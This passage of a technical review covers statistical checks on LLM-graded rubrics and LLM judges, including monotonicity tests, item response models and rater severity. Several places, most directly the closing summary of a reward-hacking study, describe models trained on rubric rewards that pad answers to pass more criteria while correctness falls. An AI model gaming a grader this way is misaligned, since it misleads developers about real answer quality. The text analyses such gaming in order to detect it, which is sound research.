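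The logistic and probit curves have almost the same shape, but difficulty affects the reward differently under each model. For example, two criteria could both have a discrimination of a = 1, with difficulties of 0 and 2. One answer passes only the easy criterion and another passes only the hard one. Under the logistic model, both answers get the same reward, because the ranking of answers depends only on the summed discriminations of the criteria they pass. Under the probit model, the reward is 0.43 for passing the easy criterion and 0.62 for passing the hard one.

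Each prompt has its own criteria and only eight answers at a time, too few to estimate a and b separately for every criterion. Yazdani and colleagues therefore train a small neural network to predict both from the text of the prompt and the criterion. At each training step, they

1. calculate the most probable θ for each new answer, using the network's current predictions,
2. use those values as rewards to update the language model, and
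3. hold the values fixed and adjust the network so that it predicts the new verdicts better.

The network's predicted difficulties had rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.48 with the actual failure rates, so the text predicts difficulty only roughly. The network cannot output a discrimination below 0.05, and a penalty pulls its discrimination values towards 1.

This design could make a bad criterion worse during training. If the language model learns to give focused diagnoses instead of listing several causes, the pass rate on that criterion will fall. Since the network can't represent a falling curve, it would probably raise the criterion's estimated difficulty. The few answers that still list several causes would then earn extra credit for passing a criterion estimated to be hard. A lower estimated discrimination would offset some of this, but the penalty discourages very low values.

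### Predicting one verdict from the others

Yazdani and colleagues tested the model by hiding one verdict at a time and predicting it from the answer's other verdicts. They measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen fail, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Prediction method | All criteria together | Within each criterion |
|---|---|---|
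| Share of other criteria passed | 0.693 | 0.658 |
| Criterion text only | 0.741 | 0.500 |
| Item response model, equal discriminations | 0.794 | 0.658 |
| Item response model, estimated discriminations | 0.795 | 0.658 |

Estimating the discriminations added only 0.001. The gain was 0.007 in a separate comparison, but that test was less demanding because the hidden verdict had already helped to determine θ. The model's advantage over simply counting passes comes from estimating how hard each criterion is. Counting passes did equally well at predicting which answers pass a given criterion.

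The figures within each criterion come close to a test of monotonicity. An average of 0.658 means that answers that pass more of the other criteria are usually more likely to pass this one too. But an average can hide bad criteria. If nine tenths of the criteria scored 0.69 and the rest scored 0.37, the average would still be 0.658. Any criterion below 0.5 is worth examining, but a criterion could also score above 0.5 even if its pass rate rises and then falls as answers pass more of the others.

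As models improve, their answers also provide less evidence about each criterion. On all four data sets, the strongest of the three models had the largest share of criteria with identical verdicts for all eight answers.

Yazdani and colleagues also tested local independence, using 48 answers per prompt. Estimated quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. Some of the rest came from criteria that were near-duplicates of each other. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, 18.5% had a larger positive correlation than the model could explain, compared with 11.2% in data simulated from the model.

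They discuss these redundant pairs most, but surplus negative correlations were more common. In simulated data, about 5% of pairs crossed the threshold for an unusual correlation in either direction. In the real data, 5.9% crossed it in the positive direction and 8.1% in the negative. Criteria with falling curves could produce this pattern, because a model that forces their curves to rise leaves negative correlations unexplained. Sound criteria that compete, such as brevity and thoroughness, could also produce it. Reading the negative pairs would be a good first step in finding bad criteria.

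### Training results

The table shows the average share of criteria passed after training with ordinary rubric points and with Rubric Response Theory.

| Base model | Rubric points | Rubric Response Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 59.4% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.7% | 53.8% |

Only the first model improved noticeably. Each figure comes from one training run per data set, so a gain of 1.7 points could partly reflect random variation in training. The reported confidence intervals cover only variation between prompts.

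Measuring improvement by the share of criteria passed is a bigger problem for judging the criteria, because a model that learned to list unnecessary causes would pass more of them and appear to have improved. Tests on HealthBench and a set of research questions showed average gains of 0.1 to 0.7 points over the rubric-points method, but they used the same measure. However, the new method produced shorter answers than the rubric-points method for all three models on all four data sets, so padding is unlikely to explain its scores.

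Another experiment added artificial errors to the verdicts and measured how far each method's training signal moved from the one given by clean verdicts. The item response model did better than counting passes in all 19 comparisons when the errors affected a random 30% of criteria, but worse in all 19 when the errors were leniency towards long answers. The model can't separate quality from a bias that affects many criteria in the same way, and neither can a matching score in a DIF analysis.

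### Putting different queries on one scale

Schmidt and colleagues study search engines and address the lack of a common scale for relative judgements across queries. A language model can rank the documents found for one query quite finely by comparing them ten at a time. But the best document for one query may be useless, while a middling one for another may answer the question in full.

Their solution is to apply the same five yes-or-no criteria to every query and use them as a common reference. If t is a document's score from the comparisons, its relevance is

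θ = τ × t + α

where the scale τ and the offset α differ between queries. The model picks the values that best predict which criteria the query's documents pass. For example, two documents might both have t = 1.5, one from a query with τ = 1 and α = −3 and the other from a query with τ = 2 and α = −2. Their relevance is then −1.5 and 1.0. The chance of meeting "does it answer the question directly?" is about 7% for the first document and 58% for the second.

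Schmidt and colleagues checked the results against 7,080 grades from 46 people who saw neither the scores nor the benchmark's labels. Across queries, the correlation between the average score and the average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795 after this adjustment. The scores ranked a useful document above a useless one 91% of the time, while the benchmark's own labels did so 65% of the time, counting ties as half. The questions the human graders answered were designed to resemble four of the five criteria, so some of the agreement reflects a shared definition of relevance. The human grades are still much stronger evidence than a score on the same rubric.

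This model also forces τ and all discriminations to be positive. That constraint is probably harmless for these five criteria. On one group of data sets, predicted pass rates differed from actual ones by an average of only 1.7 percentage points, which would be unlikely if one of the five curves fell steeply.

The method also makes monotonicity unusually easy to test, because the order of documents within a query comes from the comparisons and not from the criteria. An analyst could regress each criterion's verdicts on t and check whether the slope is positive. Schmidt and colleagues fitted a logistic regression of this kind as a baseline for their predictions. The same language model made the comparisons and judged the criteria, so it would be better to test against the human grades, using 2,268 documents with at least three grades each. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that a rubric can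 pass all their statistical checks and still miss aspects of relevance, which is why they collected human grades.

### The assumption that every criterion helps

Research on generating rubrics makes a related assumption without fitting a curve. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, treat each criterion as a vote on which of two answers is better. They assume that every criterion has a "positive edge", meaning that its vote favours the better answer on average. If the criteria's errors are also not too strongly correlated, the probability that the weighted vote picks the wrong answer is at most

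exp(−(w·μ)² / (2 × wᵀΣw))

where w holds the weights, μ the edges and Σ the covariances of the errors. Adding helpful criteria makes the numerator larger, and duplicates make the denominator larger. A criterion with a negative edge reduces w·μ and so weakens the guarantee.

A positive edge is a weaker condition than monotonicity. If answers to the same prompt are graded independently, a criterion's edge for a pair is the better answer's pass probability minus the worse one's. The pass rate for the list of causes rises and then falls across the five groups in the section on rest-score plots, but the edge averages +0.08 over all ten pairs of groups, so the criterion satisfies the assumption. Among the three highest groups, the edge averages −0.23, so whether the assumption holds depends on which answers a developer compares.

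Shen and colleagues show that generated criteria can make a grader less accurate. Without a rubric, GPT-4o picked the better answer in 55.6% of 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. With criteria that a model had written from the prompt alone, accuracy fell to 42.9%. If ties counted as errors, some of that drop may come from criteria that did not separate the answers. Otherwise, the criteria favoured the worse answer more often than the better one.

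Unlike the three item response models, their method checks each criterion's direction, discarding any that favors the output of a weak model, Llama3-8B, over that of a stronger one, GPT-4o. Accuracy rose to 73.3% with the full method, but the method also splits broad criteria, removes duplicates and reweights the rest, so this figure doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

The filter compares only two levels of quality, so it can't detect a pass rate that rises and then falls. Suppose the weak model lists several causes in 20% of its answers and the stronger one in 70%. If the filter compares one answer from each, the weak model alone passes 6% of the time, so the filter would nearly always keep the criterion. A sound criterion that separates the models less, with pass rates of 40% and 60%, would fail the same comparison 16% of the time. GPT-4o is also far behind the best current models, whose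 answers such a criterion is most likely to penalize, so adding a third, much stronger model would help detect the problem.

### Rewarding criteria for variation

A criterion that every answer passes can't help to rank them, so several methods prefer criteria whose verdicts vary. The difficulty is that variation has no direction. If a third of answers are weak, a third middling and a third excellent, these made-up criteria all vary equally:

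| Criterion | Weak | Middling | Excellent | Standard deviation of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with quality | 20% | 50% | 80% | 0.50 |
| Unrelated to quality | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Falls with quality | 80% | 50% | 20% | 0.50 |

*GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write rubrics and rewards each criterion for this standard deviation, so the three criteria in the table would earn the same bonus. Other parts of the reward may reduce this problem. For each prompt, the system writes several rubrics, generates an answer to suit each one, and scores each answer on all the rubrics. An answer that follows a harmful criterion should score badly on the other rubrics, unless they contain the same mistake. But this lowers the whole rubric's score without identifying the criterion responsible.

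The resulting rubrics ranked answers more like expert-written rubrics did. The average rank correlation with the experts' rankings was 0.457 for the largest trained model, compared with 0.160 for its base model and 0.434 for GPT-5.2. This is useful outside evidence about whole rubrics, though a good rubric can still contain a few bad criteria.

Two reward methods that Yazdani and colleagues use for comparison share this weakness. DIVA weights each criterion by the variance of its verdicts among the current answers. POW3R starts from human-assigned points and increases them for criteria whose verdicts vary more. Both methods would shift weight towards the criterion about causes if, near the end of training, half of a model's answers still listed unnecessary causes and nearly all gave the correct emergency advice.

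Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, measured what happens when a developer selects criteria only by how they behave. They chose among possible revisions by looking for verdicts that differed between answers but stayed the same between graders. Of the four approaches they tried, this one gave the most variation between answers and the best agreement between graders, but 17.84% of the chosen revisions failed a check of whether they suited the task.

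| Selection method | Variation between answers | Unsuitable revisions | Better answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special selection | 0.511 | not applicable | 48.1% |
| Behaviour only | 0.545 | 17.84% | 49.0% |
| Suitability, then behaviour | 0.530 | 0% | 49.9% |

The differences in the last column are small enough to be chance, since the test used only 750 pairs, but using the criteria with the most variation and agreement did not clearly lead to better choices of answer. Qian and colleagues remove unsuitable criteria before looking at behaviour, which is sensible, but the list of causes would probably pass a check of its wording because it sounds like good medical practice. The six sample answers that guide their selection come in strong, medium and weak versions, so a developer could also use such a panel to check whether pass rates rise with quality.

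### Turning the models into tests

The simplest change is to allow negative discriminations and fix the direction of the scale with one or two criteria that experts trust. The model then estimates the probability that each of the other criteria points the wrong way. In the example with 16 systems, the unrestricted estimate of −1.10 has a standard error of 0.58, so even a strongly reversed criterion is only just distinguishable from a flat one. Groups of eight answers are again too small, but the 48 answers per prompt that Yazdani and colleagues collected for their diagnostics would at least reveal the most strongly reversed criteria.

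Published comparisons between equal and estimated discriminations don't establish whether any criteria are reversed, because every model compared assumed that no criterion's curve falls. In *CalibratedRubric*, equal discriminations did better on the standard model-comparison measures in five of six data sets, and the measures gave conflicting results in the sixth. Schmidt and colleagues found that setting all discriminations equal raised prediction error on new data by only 1% to 2.4%. These small differences are mild evidence that strongly reversed criteria are rare, because a model that estimates discriminations could flatten the curve of such a criterion and fit the data better.

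A free slope would still miss the list of causes, whose estimated slope was slightly positive. For that, the curve has to be able to bend:

log-odds of a pass = c + a × θ + d × θ²

A negative d means the curve bends downwards. Fitting the curve to the 200 answers from the section on rest-score plots, with the rest score in place of θ, gives d = −0.41 with a standard error of 0.09. The curve peaks at a rest score of about 2.2 out of 4 and then falls. A pass rate that levels off without falling can also produce a negative d, so the analyst should compare the fitted curve with the observed pass rates before rejecting the criterion. Yazdani and colleagues tried adding lower and upper limits to the curve, in versions with three and four parameters, but they required the upper limit to exceed the lower one, so those curves always rose too.

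A developer who wants to keep a model with positive slopes can test its fit instead. The developer groups the answers by estimated quality and compares the observed number of passes in each group with the number the model predicts. For the same 200 answers, the rising logistic curve gives a chi-square of about 21 with three degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.0001). This result shows that the curve is wrong, and the gaps between observed and predicted passes show at which quality levels it fails. The estimate of quality should leave out the criterion being tested, for the same reason that a rest score does.

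Mokken's methods need no formula for the curve, but no published study appears to apply them to the criteria of a model-graded rubric. Suitable data already exist in JudgmentBench, which contains 1,314 answers to 30 legal tasks, sorted into three tiers of quality. In *CalibratedRubric*, the average rubric score rises across these tiers from 0.574 to 0.583 to 0.612. Comparing the tiers on each criterion would show which criteria's scores also rise, but with perhaps 15 answers per task in each tier, it would reliably detect only drops of about 40 percentage points or more.

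## Treating the judge as a rater whose scale can be tested

Mokken's methods can test graders as well as criteria. In the repeated-judging arrangement, the columns are graders or wordings of a grader's prompt, and the methods test whether a grader's marks rise with the quality of the answers. Psychometricians studied this in human essay markers before anyone used language models as graders.

### Human essay raters

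Wind's 2014 doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating Rater-Mediated Assessments with Rasch Measurement Theory and Mokken Scaling*, applied Mokken's models to the raters of a large writing assessment in the US state of Georgia. Wind's 2017 module explains why to avoid a precise formula. Raters have to turn an impression of a student's work into a number, and nobody understands that process well. The rubric, the rating scale and the rater's own characteristics all affect it.

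The checks are the same as for criteria, with raters in place of items. The analyst plots each rater's marks against the essays' rest scores, where an essay's rest score is the total of its marks from all the other raters. Each rater also has a scalability coefficient H.

The double monotonicity model adds a check that different raters' lines don't cross, which would mean that a rater who is stricter on weak essays is also stricter on strong ones. This matters more for raters than for criteria, because a single correction for strictness works only if a strict rater is strict at every level of quality.

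H can be high even when raters often disagree. Suppose one rater passes 70 of 100 essays and a stricter rater passes 30, all of which are among the 70. They give the same verdict on only 60 essays, and their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0.31. But H is 1 because the stricter rater never passes an essay that the other fails. A low H therefore points to a rater who orders the essays differently, whereas a low kappa could come from a difference in strictness alone.

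Wind concluded that Mokken and Rasch indicators give related but slightly different information, and that the Mokken indicators are especially promising for training raters and developing rubrics. This seems right, because a plot shows where on the scale a rater's marks stop rising, while severity and overall fit are each a single number.

Human raters usually each mark only some of the essays, which complicates a Mokken analysis. Simulations suggest that the analysis can still work if each rater shares test takers with at least two others. Language models can mark every answer cheaply, which mostly removes this problem. But the rest score is only the consensus of the other graders, and this is a bigger problem with language models because they may share more marking tendencies than human raters do.

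### Checking each step of a rating scale

*Adjacent-Categories Mokken Models for Rater-Mediated Assessments* notes that the usual Mokken models for rating scales use cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of a mark of 2 or higher. An adjacent-categories model instead treats each step on the scale separately, using the share of answers marked k among those marked either k − 1 or k.

The two can disagree. Here are made-up results for a grader who gives no credit, partial credit or full credit:

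| Rest score | None | Partial | Full | At least partial | Full, as a share of partial and full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 75% |
| High | 20% | 40% | 40% | 80% | 50% |

The grader passes the cumulative check because the shares of answers with at least partial credit and with full credit both rise from weak to stronger answers. But among answers that got any credit, the share with full credit falls from 75% for weak answers to 50% for stronger ones, because the grader mostly gives weak answers either full credit or none.

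If the two groups are the same size, an answer with partial credit has an 80% chance of coming from the high group, but an answer with full credit has only a 57% chance, so the higher mark is weaker evidence of a good answer. This can't happen when the adjacent-categories check holds at every step, because each mark is then stronger evidence that the answer came from the high group than the mark below it. The check needs more data, though, because each step uses only the answers that received one of two adjacent marks.

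### Four wordings of one prompt

Choi and colleagues fitted the graded response model to marks collected with their four wordings of each prompt. Seven language models acted as judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. They rated summaries, dialogue and chatbot answers on 14 criteria in total, and three sets of images on two criteria each.

From the fitted models, Choi and colleagues calculate four measures. The first two need no human ratings.

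| Measure | What it is | Desired value |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt consistency, C_V | How much the spread of θ among answers with the same mark varies between wordings | Below 0.1 |
| Marginal reliability, ρ | Share of the variance in estimated θ that is not estimation error | Above 0.7 |
| Breadth ratio | Gap in θ between answers with the top and bottom marks, for the model relative to humans | Near 1 |
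| Wasserstein distance, D_W | How far the model's values of θ must move to have the same distribution as the human ones | Near 0 |

For each wording, the variance of θ is calculated among answers with the same mark, then averaged over the marks. C_V is the standard deviation of these averages divided by their mean. If four wordings give averages of 0.20, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.20, the standard deviation is 0.014 and the mean is 0.20, so C_V is 0.07. A low C_V doesn't show that the judge is equally strict under every wording. If one wording lowered every answer's mark by one, the same answers would still share a mark, and C_V would not change.

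No model met both of the first two standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met them on three of the four criteria for summaries. On images, no judge got C_V below 0.16, even though ρ was between 0.80 and 0.96. More detailed instructions often helped. When GPT-4o judged how natural a dialogue sounded, its C_V fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a more detailed prompt, and to 0.01 when the prompt also asked it to reason first. (The value of ρ also depends on how varied the sampled answers are.)

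The breadth ratio was above 1 for nearly every model and criterion, and reached 4.4 for GPT-4o on the visual quality of edited images. Choi and colleagues take this to mean that the models perceive a wider range of quality than people do. It could also mean that the models rarely use their extreme marks. Suppose θ follows a normal curve and the marks track it perfectly. If humans give the top mark to 20% of answers and the bottom mark to another 20%, the medians of the two groups are 2.56 standard deviations apart. If a model gives each of these marks to only 2% of answers, the gap is 4.65 standard deviations and the ratio is 1.8, even with no difference in perception.

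None of the four measures tests whether a judge's marks rise with quality as people see it. D_W, for example, compares two distributions, so randomly shuffling a judge's θ values among the answers would leave it unchanged.

Choi and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they also plot the median θ at each human score. For the coherence of summaries, the median rises with the human score for all seven models. For the visual quality of images edited within a marked area, it levels off or falls for some models. They interpret this as a sign that the models and the human raters are judging different things. But some of the dips may be chance, because the correlation between model and human ratings was close to zero on the image tasks, and the medians would vary randomly if there were no real relationship.

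The fitted model could not have revealed these falls, because it requires every wording to have a positive discrimination. That requirement is fairly harmless here, since adding a few typing errors to a prompt is unlikely to make a judge prefer worse answers. The serious risk is still a bias that all four wordings share, which only the human scores can reveal.

### Severity and the many-facet Rasch model

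When different graders mark the same answers, the usual model is the many-facet Rasch model. It adds a term for each grader to the Rasch model:

log(P(mark k) / P(mark k − 1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

Here θ_n is the quality of answer n, δ_i is the difficulty of criterion i, and α_j is the severity of grader j. The threshold τ_k sets how hard it is to move from mark k − 1 to mark k. Raising a grader's severity by 1 multiplies the odds of getting mark k rather than mark k − 1 by 0.37, so an answer that had a 50% chance of passing a pass/fail criterion would have a 27% chance.

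The model has no discrimination parameter, so every grader's curve has the same slope. A grader whose marks fall as quality rises can't get a negative slope, and the problem can appear only as misfit. The standard misfit statistic, infit, divides the sum of the squared gaps between actual and predicted marks by the sum the model predicts. A value of 1 means the marks are as noisy as predicted, and analysts often accept values between 0.5 and 1.5.

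The table shows pass rates for five imaginary graders on equal numbers of weak (quality −2), middling (0) and excellent (2) answers. All five pass half of their answers, so the model gives them the same severity.

| Grader | Weak | Middling | Excellent | Infit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model predicts | 12% | 50% | 88% | 1.00 |
| Steeper | 2% | 50% | 98% | 0.66 |
| Flat | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2.26 |
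| Reversed | 88% | 50% | 12% | 3.52 |
| Rises and then falls | 12% | 78% | 60% | 1.47 |

Infit easily catches the flat and reversed graders. The last grader passes middling answers more often than excellent ones, yet its infit falls just inside the usual limits. These figures assume that the analyst knows each answer's true quality. If the analyst estimates quality partly from the same grader's marks, the fit will look better than it should.

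### Hate-speech ratings on a human scale and a model scale

Sachdeva and Boudol use this model throughout their hate-speech study. They placed nine language models on a scale calibrated by people, and also fitted a separate scale to the language models' ratings alone. The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.916), but differed more in how they spaced the questions. "Dehumanize", "violence" and "genocide" were much further apart on the language models' scale, which suggests that language models need stronger evidence before they agree with the most severe descriptions.

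One comment described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and language models called it violent, but 75% of the people and only 11% of the models said it called for mass killing. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the severe questions more literally. On the general question of whether a comment is hate speech, all nine models were more likely to say yes than their other ratings predicted. A rubric grader could likewise be strict on one criterion and lenient on another, which a single severity value would hide.

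Sachdeva and Boudol also checked whether each threshold τ_k was higher than the one before, as it should be on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The language models' thresholds were in order for four of the questions. "Insult" and "status" each had one step out of order, and the thresholds for the three most severe questions had no overall order. Agreement statistics did not reveal this. On the violence question, the models' agreement was 0.758 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

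In this model, the expected mark always rises with answer quality, θ, even when a criterion's thresholds are disordered. Suppose a criterion has three marks, with thresholds at −1 and 1. An answer midway between the thresholds gets the middle mark 58% of the time. If the thresholds swap places, it gets the middle mark only 16% of the time and each outer mark 42% of the time. The middle mark is then never the most likely one at any quality. Disorder is a reason to merge marks or define them better, but whether marks actually rise with quality has to be checked separately. Disorder also occurs with human respondents, and the developers of the original survey had already reduced the genocide question to two responses because of it.

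The severity estimates still have a practical use. All nine models reported signs of hatefulness more readily than the median human rater. Across a larger group of 33 models, more capable ones tended to report them less readily, with a correlation of 0.52. Reversing the order of the questions made the four least capable of the nine models significantly less likely to choose responses indicating more hatefulness. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up a response category fell by nearly half. A developer who has a cheap grader mark a whole rubric in one call should therefore check whether the order of the criteria changes the verdicts.

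### Severity, halo and new versions in essay grading

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli had 12 language models mark 977 Brazilian school essays three times each. The essays already had human marks on five competencies, totaling up to 1,000 points. Eleven of the models also marked 1,400 English essays from four sets, each with marks from two trained people. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses before collecting the data, but the only evidence for this is the author's own records, because the plan was posted publicly afterwards.

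The largest effect was severity. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the Brazilian essays 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it, a range of 219 points, which is more than one standard deviation of the human marks. Yet all 12 models correlated similarly with the human marks, from 0.47 to 0.56, because a constant offset does not affect a correlation. On the English essays, the standard deviation of the models' severities was 8 to 15 times the standard deviation implied by the gap between the two trained raters.

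A constant offset also has no effect on monotonicity. If one grader marks every answer to a prompt, its severity doesn't change how the answers rank, but it can change which ones reach a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays in the sample passed under the human reference but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. Correcting Nova Lite's average severity with 100 human-marked essays reduced this share to 10%, but 16% of all essays then passed when they should have failed.

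A single correction for severity may not be enough, because severity can change with essay quality. On the Brazilian essays, the models gave the weakest fifth 62 points more than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Part of this is regression to the mean, since some essays were in the top fifth because a human marker had been generous, and any second marker would have given them less. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one human rater's marks and compared the models with a second rater. In two of the four sets, all 11 models still gave a narrower range of marks than people did. The third set showed no such effect, and in the fourth, which contained long narratives, the models mostly spread their marks more widely than people did.

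A compressed scale can still be monotone, meaning that better essays get higher marks on average. If the human averages for the weakest and strongest fifths of essays were 300 and 850, the models' averages would be 362 and 634, which span about half the range. But the differences between the best essays would be small relative to the noise. Compression also breaks the many-facet Rasch model's assumption that a grader is equally severe at every level of quality. Wind's check for crossing lines would test that assumption directly.

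Changing to a new version of a model often changed its severity by a large amount:

| Old and new version | Change in average mark, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Sunkavalli predicted that severity would shift while agreement with people stayed the same, but agreement also changed in four of the five cases. Marking the same 20 essays with both versions would usually detect every shift except Opus's, which would take about 100 essays.

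These shifts could cause a false alarm in a monotonicity check. Suppose a developer collects verdicts for a year while the models that write the answers improve. If a stricter version of the grader replaces the original halfway through, the later, better answers may pass a criterion less often than the earlier ones, even though each version passes good answers more often than bad ones. Analysing each version's verdicts separately avoids this.

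Severity also depended on the rubric. Asking for one overall mark instead of five separate ones on the same essays shifted some models' severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations, almost as much as the largest shift in the differential functioning analysis (0.84 standard deviations, between the Brazilian and English essays). A severity estimate from one rubric may therefore be of little use for another.

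Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between a grader's marks on different competencies after removing what the Rasch model predicted. In the planned comparison, halo averaged 0.26 for the models and 0.15 for trained people, but the two groups had marked different essays with different rubrics. When the models later marked the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people. It is therefore unsettled whether models show an unusual amount of halo. Marking each competency in a separate call reduced the median halo among six cheaper models from 0.31 to 0.16.

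Infit values in the study ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, well below the expected value of 1. Sunkavalli attributes this to local dependence, since marks that share a general impression (a halo effect) vary less than the model expects. In the table of imaginary graders, a steep rising curve also gives a low infit. But a low infit is poor evidence that a grader's curve rises everywhere, because the halo effect could lower it enough to hide a dip. Sunkavalli sensibly treats the Rasch model as a description and checks each conclusion about severity against the plain averages.

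### Cases that people find easy and models find hard

Misfit can also be a property of the answer. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) looks for answers whose marks remain unpredictable after the many-facet model has accounted for quality, severity and the scale. It uses 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had rated for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Seventeen open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters each rated the same summaries.

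They fitted the model separately to the human and machine ratings. For each summary and dimension, they then averaged the absolute gap between actual and predicted marks across each group's raters, and called this average "residual hardness". The two groups' quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37, but their residual hardness had a correlation of only 0.15. Using just the experts and the seven largest models raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69, while the rank correlation for hardness stayed at 0.09.

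The clearest difference between models and people was in which dimensions were hard for them. A case counted as hard for a group if its difficulty was above that group's median. By this measure, 75% of the consistency ratings were hard for models and 51% for people, compared with 35% and 57% of the coherence ratings. Checking a summary's consistency requires comparing it carefully with its source, which these small models may do badly. This suggests that human checks of a rubric should focus more on criteria about factual accuracy.

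The low correlation for hardness probably overstates how different the two groups are, because an average over eight raters is noisy and noise lowers correlations. Splitting the human panel in half and comparing the halves would show how high the correlation could be. Hardness also seems to measure something slightly different in each group. Among people, it was closely tied to disagreement between raters, with correlations of −0.83 to −0.87 with a weighted measure of agreement. Among models, those correlations were weaker, at −0.37 to −0.62.

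The data would also allow a test of monotonicity, which residual hardness doesn't provide. If a judge marked down the very best summaries, its marks there would be lower than predicted, but residual hardness uses the absolute value of the gap, so those summaries would only look hard to judge. Plotting the signed gaps against the experts' quality ratings would show whether the models' marks are lower than predicted for the best summaries. Cong and colleagues also force the thresholds to be in order, so their analysis could not have found the disorder that Sachdeva and Boudol found.

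### Estimates of grading ability

An earlier paper from the same group, *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, treats the grader as the test taker. Seventeen open-weight models sorted students' short science answers into five categories, such as "correct", "contradictory" and "partially correct but incomplete". Experts had already labelled the answers. The paper adds one term to the Rasch model to adjust for how well each grader handles each question. This matters because several students answered each question, and a grader that misinterprets a question will probably misgrade many of the answers to it.

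On one of the two data sets, estimated ability ranged from −1.12 for a grader with 0.8 billion parameters, which was 20% accurate, to 0.81 for Gemma-3-12B, which was 55% accurate. Ability and plain accuracy put all 17 graders in the same order, as expected when every grader marks every answer and all the slopes are equal. The item response model therefore adds almost nothing to the ranking of graders, and is mainly useful for estimating which answers are hard to grade.

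The graders' estimated abilities were very stable, with a correlation of 0.996 between estimates from two halves of the answers. The answers' estimated difficulties were less stable, with a correlation of 0.79 between estimates from two halves of the graders. Answers less similar in meaning to the reference answer tended to be harder to grade, though no single feature explained much of the difficulty.

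Accuracy dropped steeply on the hardest fifth of answers, to 17% for Gemma-3-12B and 2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Some drop was inevitable because the difficulty estimates come from the same grading errors. As answers got harder, the graders also more often chose "partially correct" for answers that belonged in other categories. In a rubric with partial credit, this error would pull marks towards the middle and make it harder to tell good answers from excellent ones.

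Some of the hardest answers may have wrong expert labels. On those answers, the stronger graders would be marked wrong more often than the weaker ones, just as strong models miss benchmark questions with faulty answer keys. A model with equal slopes can't distinguish a mislabeled answer from one that is hard to grade, because it assumes that better graders always do better. Giving each answer its own slope could in principle separate the two, but 17 graders are too few to estimate thousands of slopes reliably. A simpler approach is to sort the hardest answers by how often the best few graders agree on a label that differs from the expert's, and have an expert read the answers with the most agreement first.

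### Running Wind's check on language models

The marks that Sunkavalli released could be used to test each grader directly. An analyst could total the marks from unrelated models, divide the 977 Brazilian essays into five groups by that total, and plot each grader's marks across the groups. Each group would have about 195 essays, enough to detect a drop of about 13 percentage points in the share of essays that reach a given mark. The English essays could instead be grouped by the two trained raters' marks. This would remove any bias the models share, but with 350 essays in each set, the smallest detectable drop would rise to about 21 percentage points.

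## Why agreement among criteria does not establish quality

Most tests of a rubric compare its criteria with one another, so θ is whatever the criteria have in common. If most of them reward length, θ is length rather than the answer quality the developer hopes to measure, and a criterion that measures something more important will look like the faulty one.

### Six criteria that follow length

Suppose a rubric has seven criteria. Six require things that long answers usually contain, such as background information or a worked example. Long answers pass each of these 90% of the time and short answers 10%. The seventh requires the main claim to be correct, and accurate answers pass it 90% of the time and inaccurate ones 10%. Half of the answers are long, half are accurate, and accuracy is independent of length.

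The table includes internal consistency, a measure of reliability that is high when answers that pass some criteria also tend to pass the others.

| | All seven criteria | Without the accuracy criterion |
|---|---|---|
| H of each length criterion | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| H of the accuracy criterion | 0.00 | |
| H of the whole rubric | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Internal consistency | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Correlation of the total with length | 0.94 | 0.96 |
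| Correlation of the total with accuracy | 0.16 | 0.00 |

The six length criteria form a strong scale by Mokken's convention. They also pass the monotonicity check, since an answer's chance of passing any one of them rises from 10% to 90%, without ever falling, as the number it passes of the other five rises from 0 to 5. The accuracy criterion has a pass rate of 50% at every rest score, which doesn't violate monotonicity. The automated selection procedure would still leave it out, and purification would drop it from a DIF matching score if one group's answers were more accurate. Removing it improves every internal statistic, but the score is then no longer related to accuracy.

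No statistic computed only from the verdicts can show whether the criteria that agree are tracking quality. Suppose six criteria follow length and a seventh follows accuracy. If the six followed accuracy and the seventh followed length, with the same pass rates, the table of verdicts would have exactly the same distribution. Removing the seventh would be right only in the second case, but any method that uses only the verdicts gives the same advice in both, so it is wrong in one of them.

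In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical and science questions with rubric scores as the reward. Strong judges who read the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while strong judges without a rubric preferred the original model's. The gains were mostly in completeness and in criteria that require something to be present. Factual correctness, conciseness and relevance got worse. The evidence connecting these criteria to longer answers is only correlational, and the judges without a rubric were also language models. But a general preference for long answers can't explain why those judges preferred the original model, because it would have favoured the trained one.

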